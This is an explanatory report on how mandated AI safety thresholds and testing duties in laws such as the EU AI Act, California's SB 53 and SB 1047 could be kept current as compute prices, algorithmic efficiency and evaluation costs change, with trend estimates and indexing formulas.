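# Keeping mandated AI safety requirements current as compute and evaluation costs change

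## What does it mean to update a safety requirement when costs change?

A safety requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a duty that a law or technical standard places on a model's developer, such as testing the model before release, reporting accidents, hiring an auditor, or protecting the model from theft. In 2023 and 2024, lawmakers began writing such duties for the most capable general-purpose models, with numerical thresholds for when they apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set its threshold at 10^26. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, uses the same threshold as the order and adds a test of annual revenue.

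The numbers in a safety requirement stay fixed while the price of computing, the amount of computing a model needs to reach a given ability, and the cost of testing it properly all change. A fixed threshold set in operations tends to cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold set in dollars can cover fewer models over time. Updating a requirement means changing its numbers or text so that it keeps doing what its makers intended, and much of the difficulty is in saying what they intended.

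### Operations, models and tests

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, such as 2.5 × 1.3. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 such chips running for a year. Running 20,000 chips for half a year would give the same training compute, because the total number of operations is the same.

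A trained model uses computation whenever it answers or acts. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this stage inference, and the operations it takes are inference compute. Giving a model the same mathematics problem a hundred times and keeping the most common answer takes about a hundred times the inference compute of asking once. This often gives better results, with no change in training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 when it samples and reasons at length. It also reports that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none imposes duties on inference.

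A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition, with some based on relative capability and others on risk or training compute. In March 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 among the examples, and newer models have since overtaken both. SB 53 sets a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

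Two kinds of progress, which are easy to confuse, make such a model cheaper to produce. The first is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. If a new training method is twice as efficient, a model that needed 10^26 operations needs only 5 × 10^25. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives one estimate of this gain, about 3.2 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to nearly 7. The second is a fall in the price of compute, which is how many dollars an operation costs. If the price halves, the model still needs 10^26 operations, but they cost the developer half as much.

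An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can or will do. It may be a benchmark, such as two hundred biology questions with a fixed answer key, or red-teaming, in which specialists spend days trying to make the model behave in ways the developer meant to prevent. The result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability by giving it tools, more attempts and more inference compute. A model that fails a hacking exercise in one try may pass when given fifty. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) points out that scores taken at a fixed budget can understate what systems can do or even rank them in the wrong order.

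### Who, what and how much

Costs affect three parts of a requirement: its scope (who has to comply), its content (what they have to do) and its amount (how much of it they have to do). The text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's online archive of AI laws, contains all three.

Compute and revenue thresholds determine the scope. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations. The content includes reporting serious incidents and publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The amount is mostly expressed as time limits. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, and a summary of internal risk assessments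 is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

Most of the argument about updating concerns scope, because the most conspicuous numbers are there. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny when some quantity exceeds a set value. The quantity can describe the developer (its headcount or revenue), the resources spent on the model, the model's test results, or its effect on the world, such as its number of users. All of these are proxies for something harder to measure. Training compute is practical because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they can get test results only once there is a model to test.

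But moving a scope threshold doesn't change the other two parts, which are the tests a developer must run and the effort it must put into them. A developer well above 10^26 stays covered whether the legislature doubles or halves the number. SB 53 gives few figures for tests or effort. It leaves the developer's own framework to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and sets no minimum number of attempts, staff-days or operations. A developer could therefore satisfy the letter of a requirement for years by running the same test with the same effort on much more capable models, while detecting less and less of what those models can do.

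### A count, a sum of money, or a phrase

Legislators can write a requirement as a physical count (10^26 operations), as a sum of money ($100 million) or as a standard in words ("state of the art", "reasonable care"). Suppose that on the day a law passes, one dollar buys 10^18 operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. Then suppose the price of compute halves and legislators leave the law unchanged.

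The threshold set as a count of operations still covers the same models as before, but a run that reaches it now costs $50 million, so more developers can afford to train a model it covers. The threshold set as a sum of money now buys 2 × 10^26 operations, so new models between 10^26 and that figure are no longer covered, although they are no less capable than models of that size were before. The requirement set as a phrase keeps its wording but may become stricter, if cheaper computing leads good developers to test more and a regulator or court expects the rest to follow.

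Result-oriented requirements are common in European law. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the AI Act as setting obligations of this kind and leaving the technical detail to standards and codes of practice. A duty written this way is durable, but whoever writes the standard has to do the updating, and developers are less sure at any given time what will satisfy the duty.

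The amount of computation a developer uses and the amount it spends can diverge for reasons other than price changes. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of training data. Machine-generated text is cheap but uses a lot of computation, while human-written text is expensive and uses none. A developer could change the mix to stay under one kind of limit. They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the requirement on its own.

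SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, instead required a model to meet both thresholds. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), its main definition covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. If compute had become cheaper, some models above the operations threshold would have fallen outside the definition because they cost too little to train. The legal blog Inside Global Tech noted that a state agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but not the dollar figure. Lowering the operations threshold would therefore not have brought a $60 million model under that definition.

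### Three ways to update

Indexation changes a legal number automatically, by a formula tied to a published series. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts every year from 2026 using California's consumer price index, which tracks the prices of what households buy. In a year when consumer prices rose 3% and the price of compute halved, its $100 million threshold would have risen to $103 million, enough to buy more than twice as much compute as before. A formula can also follow the technology. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that stays one order of magnitude below the largest training run to date, though they would still let regulators override it.

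In periodic review, a named body reassesses the requirement on a schedule. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the law's definitions every year, with a first deadline of January 1, 2027, and to recommend changes to the legislature. Casper and colleagues suggest more frequent reviews, every three or six months, and Heim and Koessler, writing about the US executive order, wanted one at least every couple of months. A law can also grant a power to amend without setting a formula, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the AI Act's provision for updating its threshold this way.

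Authorities can amend a requirement using what developers and users report to them about accidents, test results, and money and compute spent. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that incident reporting begin with a narrow list of harms, and that agencies regularly review the reports and revise the list in response. They cite as precedent California's data-breach notification law, which the legislature has widened several times as new threats became known.

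The three can work together, and probably have to. A formula is quick and predictable, and a developer planning a training run can use it to work out next year's number. But a formula can't correct for tracking the wrong thing. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as adjust its value, and only a person or body with the authority to do so can decide that training compute is no longer the right quantity to measure.

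### Constant burden or constant protection

Updating a safety requirement can mean keeping the burden on industry constant, so that the requirement still applies to developers with similar resources and costs them about the same. It can also mean keeping the protection constant, so that a model capable of a given amount of harm gets the same checks next year as it would this year. One number can achieve both aims while costs are stable, but when costs change, each aim requires a different number.

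The table continues the example of a law passed when 10^26 operations cost $100 million. The measure of burden is the smallest training run the law covers, and the measure of protection is the capability of the model it produces. The dollar figures are the cost of that smallest run after the change.

| Change since the law passed | Threshold for constant protection | Threshold for constant burden |
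|---|---|---|
| Compute costs half as much | 10^26 ($50 million) | 2 × 10^26 ($100 million) |
| Training needs half the compute | 5 × 10^25 ($50 million) | 10^26 ($100 million) |
| Both | 5 × 10^25 ($25 million) | 2 × 10^26 ($100 million) |

If the price of compute and the compute needed for a given capability each halve once, the two thresholds end up a factor of four apart. Heim and Koessler acknowledge drawbacks to both choices. A regulator who raises the threshold only because compute is cheaper spares smaller developers but accepts more risk for everyone else, because a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when those operations cost less. Lowering the threshold to keep pace with better algorithms holds capability steady but draws in start-ups and academic groups, which the regulator must then oversee.

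While amending SB 1047, California legislators moved from fixing a level of capability towards fixing a level of wealth. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the commentator who writes as thezvi, describes the change. An earlier draft covered any model trained with 10^26 operations, and also any model expected to match what 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024. The second test would have kept the capability threshold the same however cheap such models became. The amended text dropped that test and added the $100 million condition, which is much closer to a wealth threshold. SB 53 leaves part of the choice for later. Its findings call for legislation that tracks the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, but acknowledge that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

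The same choice applies to the amount of testing. Suppose a rule requires 1,000 attempts at making a model assist with a cyberattack, and the price of running the model halves. A regulator keeping the burden constant could require 2,000 attempts for the same total cost. To keep protection constant, it would have to work out how many attempts are now needed to find out what the model can do, which could be 1,000 or 50,000.

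Holding capability steady only approximates holding protection steady. Heim and Koessler observe that the harm a given capability can do depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society has adapted. They conclude that gains in algorithmic efficiency set an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. That limit seems too low, because constant protection could require a faster cut if attackers multiply or if inference compute lets small models do what only large ones did before.

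## Which AI costs are falling, and which are rising?

The price of a fixed level of AI capability is falling quickly, while the price of running or testing the best model available at any given time is rising. A regulator who looks at only one of these trends could badly misjudge what a safety requirement costs. Below, a fall of 5x a year means that something costing $100 today will cost $20 in a year.

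### Chips and training runs

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that the AI chip performance a dollar buys grew about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, a fixed amount of computing costs about a third less each year. The group divided the total rated performance of the chips sold each quarter by buyers' inflation-adjusted spending on them. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

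These prices cover only the chips, not the rest of the server or the margin a cloud company adds when it rents out the hardware. Epoch AI also weights each operation by its size in bits, so two 8-bit operations count the same as one 16-bit operation. If a legal threshold counts every operation equally and developers move to smaller operations, the price of each counted operation could fall faster than the 49% figure implies.

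Better training methods seem to save much more than better chips do, but estimates vary widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, draws on work published between 2024 and 2026 to estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by 3x to 60x a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6x from Anson Ho and colleagues, but uses a more cautious 3x in its own projection.

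Some of this spread comes from a lack of data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues tried to measure the change directly by grouping models into narrow bands of estimated capability and comparing how much training compute earlier and later models needed. Their estimates of the reduction ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, and they call the method quite unreliable because they had so few models to compare.

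The estimates also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures all come to roughly 3x or 4x a year by coincidence. Two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats a similar match between training and running costs as real agreement. It pools four estimates, giving half the weight to the price of running models and a sixth to each of the others.

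For a threshold set in training compute, it seems safer not to treat falling prices as evidence of an equal fall in the compute needed for training. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation, and the small model can then do much of the same work for far less money. The price to users falls steeply, but someone still had to train the large model, and the compute needed to reach that capability for the first time may have changed much less.

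The cost of the largest training runs is rising because frontier developers have increased compute faster than its price has fallen. *From AGI to ASI* reports that the compute in the largest runs has grown about 4x a year over the last decade, while the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5x a year. This implies that spending on the largest runs has grown about 2.7x a year. Suppose a record-setting model costs $100 million to train today. If chips improve 1.5x and algorithms 3x over the next year, matching that model would then cost about $22 million, but a new record-setter with 4x the compute would cost about $270 million.

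### The price of a token

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached each of several performance levels on six benchmarks. The price fell between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the level. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a much smaller model, Phi 4, scored 53% at $0.12. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score fell about 40x a year, but warned that the steepest falls in its analysis were recent and might not last.

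In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured the whole market and found a much slower decline. The study uses 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers to compare two kinds of index. A matched-model index follows the price of each model from month to month. If a provider releases a better model at the price of its old one, buyers get more for their money, but this index records no change because neither model's price has moved.

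The other kind is a hedonic index, which estimates how the market prices quality and then tracks the price of a constant amount of it. Zhu fits this equation to the models on sale:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

Here β measures how much more a capable model costs than a weak one, and δ measures how much cheaper or more expensive a model of the same capability is in a given month. Zhu estimated each model's capability as a single number from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Because the relation between price and capability shifts over time, Zhu refits the equation on successive 13-month windows, keeps the final month's change from each, and chains those changes together.

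From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). The matched-model index fell 7%. The average posted price rose slightly, so all of the hedonic decline came from the release of better models at similar prices.

The 40% figure depends heavily on how Zhu measured capability. Ten older benchmarks put early and recent models on one scale. Zhu could test nine of them, and six showed signs that newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the distances between them and cut the estimated rate of decline by more than half under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error. Across all versions of the analysis, the central estimates range from 29% to 59% a year.

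The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when cheap and capable new models entered the index, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. An annual rate fitted to these data is therefore a poor forecast of the next year.

Zhu and Epoch AI estimate different rates of price decline partly because Zhu tracks the whole market, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model above a given performance level. That can't be the full explanation, because when Zhu tracked the cheapest model above each of two capability levels, the price fell only 37% and 57% a year. The choice of months and performance levels probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

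### The price of a finished task

An answer can cost more even when the price per token falls, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply. A model that costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens costs twice as much per task.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running whole benchmarks. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (which tests whether a model can fix real software faults) and a set of competition mathematics problems. They then fitted an equation relating the price of a run to the model's score and the date. The date term gives the yearly change in price at a constant score.

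Their main results leave out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, since a buyer who cares about cost would ignore it.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a constant score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32.2x |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5x to 10x a year. The software figure rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes a price rise. The rate varies with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell about 31x a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7x in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues also excluded price rises that came from cheap providers dropping old models, which probably makes the falls look a little steeper.

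To find out how much of the decline came from better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. On GPQA Diamond, the price of these models fell 4.6x a year, or about 3.2x after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses this 3.2x figure for inference prices, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Using Epoch AI's 49% figure for hardware would give 3.1x, which is nearly the same.

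Meanwhile, the cost of running the best-scoring model at the time on these benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year. Both trends can hold because the falling price is for a fixed score, while the rising cost is for whichever model scores highest that year. Suppose that reaching the record score on a benchmark costs $100 this year. If the price of that score falls 7x, it will cost about $14 next year. By then, a larger model that reasons for longer will hold a higher record, and if frontier costs have risen 5x, running that model will cost $500. The new record will then cost 35 times as much as the old one in the same year, even if every token has become cheaper.

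Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the price of inference falls 10x but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the bill rises 10x. To check how much of the improvement in scores accompanied higher spending, they held the cost of a run constant. This cut the yearly improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond and by less than a fifth on the mathematics and software benchmarks. The range of 3x to 18x needs some caution because the paper's frontier group, the models that set a record, has only seven models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks.

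Researchers disagree about how long a new capability stays expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that relying on more inference imposes lasting costs each time someone uses a model. In a reply, Epoch AI pointed out that Ord's cost comparison included only models that were the best available at their release. Smaller models soon match them, so the price of any given capability drops. Users who can wait benefit from the lower price, but a developer required to test a model before release has to pay for the tests when the model is at its most expensive.

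Zhu also built an index of the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The index rises by the equivalent of 120% a year when built from 7-month windows, but falls by 38% a year when built from 13-month windows. Both estimates have uncertainty intervals that include no change, so neither establishes a trend.

These two series cover different periods as well as using different window lengths, because each can begin only after its first window has filled. The 7-month version covers September 2025 to July 2026, while the 13-month version covers only March to July 2026. The token counts are a bigger problem because they come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn a result for the price per task that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

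This doesn't refute a study by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, which Zhu cites as finding that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13x a year since 2023. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each level, and Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models involved. The lowest price for a task may well have fallen a lot while the typical price hardly changed.

### What it costs to test a model

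The automated part of an evaluation costs much less than training. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800 in fees to model providers.

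Longer tasks make evaluations more expensive. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), running a model once through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and a version of the test that includes images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Gundlach and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task testing its o3 model at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles. They also found that the average cost of running a benchmark, across all the models they studied, including weak ones, stayed flat or rose even though tokens became cheaper.

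Most of these benchmarks measure ordinary skills, such as coding and customer service. To test a dangerous skill such as hacking, testers also have to pay for elicitation, including repeated attempts. If one pass costs $500, fifty cost $25,000, which is still a small sum for a frontier developer but perhaps not for an academic group checking its claims.

These figures are also less precise than they appear. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that costs reported by others, or estimated from a sample of tasks, may not match the cost of running an agent on the whole benchmark. That cost depends on the task and on the software around the model, since an agent may keep rereading files and rerunning tests until something works. Leaderboards also differ in how they count costs.

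One way to save money is to run less of the test. *EarlyEval* describes a method that predicts a run's outcome before it finishes, and reports that this uses far fewer tokens while preserving both the ranking of agents and their success rates. The success rates matter more for safety testing, because knowing that one model is better than another at hacking doesn't show whether either is good enough to be dangerous. Zhu's experience with the six suspect benchmarks also shows that a ranking can stay the same even when all the gaps between scores change.

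Other parts of an evaluation, such as red-teaming, consist mainly of skilled work, and cheaper chips do little to lower their cost. To establish a human baseline, testers pay qualified people to attempt the same tasks as the model and learn how hard the tasks are. In a laboratory uplift trial, volunteers try to carry out biological procedures with or without a model's help, while staff supervise them and judge the results.

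The cost of a human baseline grows with the length of the task, and human attempts have to get longer as models learn to handle longer tasks. Suppose that testers want five people to attempt each of twenty tasks, and that each attempt takes a 40-hour working week. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, those 4,000 hours would cost $400,000, which is ten times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on more than 21,000 agent runs.

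Labour therefore limits how far the cost of a test can fall. Take a test that needs $50,000 of computing and $50,000 of skilled work. If the computing gets 7x cheaper each year, the total drops to about $57,000 in the first year and $51,000 in the second, then barely changes. If the developer instead has to run the same test on each year's best model, and the cost of that computing rises 5x, the total reaches $300,000 in the first year. Developers could hand some of the skilled work to AI systems, so that more of the total would depend on the price of compute, but someone would still have to check that the automated tester finds what a specialist would.

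The cost of compliance is no more stable as a share of development cost. Suppose that testing, auditing and reporting cost $2 million for a model that costs $100 million to train, a share of 2%. At the rates used earlier for training, a developer that matches this model a year later spends $22 million on training. If the requirements don't change and compliance still costs $2 million, that developer's share rises to 9%. A developer that stays at the frontier spends $270 million on training, and its share falls to 0.7%.

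The table gathers the measured rates.

| Item | Direction | Rate per year | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed amount of chip performance | Falling | About 1.5x | Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 |
| Training compute for a fixed capability | Falling | 3x to 60x across studies | Barnett | 2026 |
| Compute in the largest training runs | Rising | About 4x | *From AGI to ASI* | Decade to 2026 |
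| Price per token, cheapest model at a fixed score | Falling | 9x to 900x | Epoch AI | 2025 |
| Price per token at constant capability, whole market | Falling in 2025, flat in early 2026 | About 1.7x | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | Falling | 5x to 10x | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 |
| Price of a fixed level of performance, cheapest route | Falling | About 13x | Emberson and Roodman, cited by Zhu | Since 2023 |
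| Price per completed task at constant capability, whole market | Not established | From a 38% fall to a 120% rise | Zhu | April 2025 to July 2026 |
| Cost of running the best model on a benchmark | Rising | 3x to 18x | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 |
| Average cost of running a benchmark, all models | Flat or rising | No single rate | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 |

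## What could a threshold be indexed to?

If a statute fixes the threshold at 10^26 operations, the number of models above it grows every year, while models as capable as the ones legislators had in mind begin to appear below it. Indexing the threshold to a published series can reduce one of these problems but usually makes the other worse.

To compare the possible series, suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations when a run of that size costs $100 million and the largest run to date used 5 × 10^25. Each year after that, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, training methods become three times as efficient, consumer prices rise 3% and the largest run grows fivefold. These rates are illustrative, but all are close to measured ones. The starting price is the upper end of a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations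 at $70 million to $100 million, according to Harned in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

### No index

Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models a fixed threshold would cover. Using 2017 to 2023 releases from Epoch AI's database of notable models, they modelled how training compute might be distributed across new releases up to 2028 and counted the models above each threshold. Their median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, the range is 103 to 306. They also forecast that each year will add more newly covered models than the year before.

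Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives somewhat higher numbers, about a year ahead of Kumar and Manning. In its median projection, 10 models exceed 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Epoch AI first projected the largest training run of each future year from hardware spending, computing speed per dollar of hardware, and run length. It then assumed that other models would trail the largest one in roughly the pattern they have followed since 2010, with an adjustment for how many cluster near the top.

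The number of models expected to exceed 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on investment. If investment levels off once developers finish the computing clusters they are already building, Epoch AI projects about 10 such models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment booms and spreads across more developers, it projects 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. Raising the threshold once, to 10^27, would help only briefly, because in the median projection models above 10^27 appear a year after those above 10^26, and more than 100 of them exist by 2030.

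Public counts can't yet show which forecast is closer. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes used at least 10^25 operations, but none is newer than mid-2025. The only estimates above 10^26 are about 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3 and a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Eight models on the list have no estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores. In its checks, these inferences were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 10^26 could easily be above or below the threshold. The projection of 30 models by the start of 2027 may be right, but outsiders would struggle to confirm it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that existing thresholds rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, so regulators have a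 similar problem.

A fixed threshold also misses models that reach the same capability with less compute. After three years in the example, training methods are 27 times as efficient, so the capability that once needed 10^26 operations needs only about 3.7 × 10^24. Developers have other ways to stay below the threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further on new data), reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model after training it, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute.

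Harned describes how a company could use distillation to avoid the EU's threshold. The company could train a large model, never offer it in the EU, and use it to train a smaller one with fewer than 10^25 operations that performs nearly as well. Harned doubts that this would always work, because the AI Act allows classification on grounds other than compute.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends reviewing thresholds at least once a year because they can become too loose or too strict. A threshold can also be both at once. By the third year of the example, 10^26 is 27 times too high to catch the original capability, yet the largest run is more than 60 times above 10^26.

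### Consumer prices

SB 1047 paired its compute threshold with a sum of money and indexed the money to consumer prices:

threshold in year t = $100 million × (consumer prices in year t ÷ consumer prices in the base year)

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the final text sent to the governor, would have adjusted its dollar thresholds for inflation starting in 2026. The adjustment would have used the latest calendar-year change in the California Department of Industrial Relations' consumer price index and rounded the result to the nearest $100.

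The data for this index are public and hard for an AI developer to manipulate, and some bank regulators index thresholds the same way. But the index tracks general inflation rather than the price of compute. After three years in the example, the threshold is $109.3 million, which buys about 3 × 10^26 operations. An unadjusted $100 million would buy 2.7 × 10^26. Most of the drift comes from cheaper compute, and the inflation adjustment adds a little more.

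The bill also applied the same index to the $500 million of damage that could make a cyberattack a "critical harm". Consumer prices suit that number better, because general inflation raises the cost of repairing ordinary property. The same index therefore won't necessarily suit every dollar figure in a law.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that if lawmakers are worried about barriers to competition, a threshold based on development cost could limit regulation to models that take a lot of capital to build. For that aim, 3 × 10^26 after three years is roughly right, since a developer would still need about the same real resources to reach it.

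The final text of SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating two compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The thresholds were 10^26 operations for training a new model and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered one. This requirement contradicts Arnold and Bernardo (2025), who write in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, that the final draft had no way to update except the inflation adjustment.

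The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models identified as likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and the views of industry, academics and others. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the result. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original numbers would have stayed in force until it acted.

Arnold and Bernardo are right about the cost threshold, however. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, only future legislation could have changed it. In the third year of the example, the agency could therefore have raised the compute threshold to 10^27 and exempted many models from the law, but lowering it would not have brought in any newly trained model that cost less than $109.3 million.

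New York has since dropped a similar condition. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that the state's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million floor for compute costs and covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions.

### The price of compute

An index of compute prices can keep the cost of reaching a threshold constant:

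threshold in year t = 10^26 × (operations per dollar in year t ÷ operations per dollar in the base year)

After three years, the threshold is 2.7 × 10^26 operations, which cost $100 million. Applied in reverse to a money threshold, the same index would lower $100 million to $36.4 million, the cost of 10^26 operations by then. Indexed this way, SB 1047's money threshold would have stayed in line with its original compute threshold, but it would also have become redundant.

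A statistical office could publish such a series, but it would first have to define the product being priced. Epoch AI puts the cost of an Nvidia H100 chip in 2023, including its share of the server and network, at $24,000 to $48,000. The chip's rated speed roughly doubles when it works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and real training runs achieve perhaps 20% to 60% of the rated speed. Combining the extremes, the price of an operation could vary by a factor of 12.

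Much of this variation does not affect an index, because an index measures only changes since the base year. If every estimate assumes 40% of the rated speed, the 40% cancels out. The index becomes inaccurate when the product changes, as when developers move to smaller operations.

SB 1047 required developers to reasonably assess average cloud prices at the start of training. A company close to the threshold could have chosen assumptions that kept it below. A published price would remove that discretion, and its errors would probably be tolerable. Epoch AI projected that chip performance per dollar would grow by a factor of 1.3 a year, but its more recent measurement is 1.49. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 operations would be 2.2 × 10^26 at the first rate and 3.3 × 10^26 at the second.

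This index can't follow risk, because cheaper hardware only changes how many developers can reach the threshold, as Heim and Koessler point out.

### Compute adjusted for efficiency

To keep capability constant, a regulator could divide the threshold by the gain in algorithmic efficiency:

threshold in year t = 10^26 ÷ (efficiency in year t ÷ efficiency in the base year)

With efficiency tripling each year, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. By then, a run of that size costs about $1.35 million, which many start-ups and some university groups could afford.

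This formula is probably the closest to what a safety regulator wants, but it has the weakest data. It needs the training compute and test results of comparable models over several years, and developers have been publishing fewer details about training. Differences in the estimated rate also compound. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives an interval of 1.5x to nearly 7x a year. Over three years, the two ends of that interval lead to thresholds of about 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^23, a hundredfold difference.

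Ho and colleagues' median estimate of 10x a year would lower the threshold to 10^23. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably passed that level. An agency that chose the wrong estimate could therefore have to supervise hundreds of extra models, or miss most of the models it was looking for.

It seems unwise to let a series this uncertain change legal duties automatically. A regulator could still use it to decide which smaller models to test. If several models trained with around 4 × 10^24 operations matched the original capability, the regulator would have direct evidence for lowering the threshold.

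### A fraction of the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold follows the record for training compute:

threshold in year t = 1/10 × largest training run to date

In the example, it starts at 5 × 10^24, passes 10^26 late in the second year and reaches 6.25 × 10^26 after three years. A run of that size then costs $228 million.

The main attraction of a threshold set relative to the largest training run is that it would cover a manageable number of models. Kumar and Manning forecast that from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest run. Epoch AI's median projection is 11 such models in 2030, with 3 and 56 in its two alternative scenarios. A regulator with a fixed staff could plan for about a dozen models a year much more easily than for hundreds.

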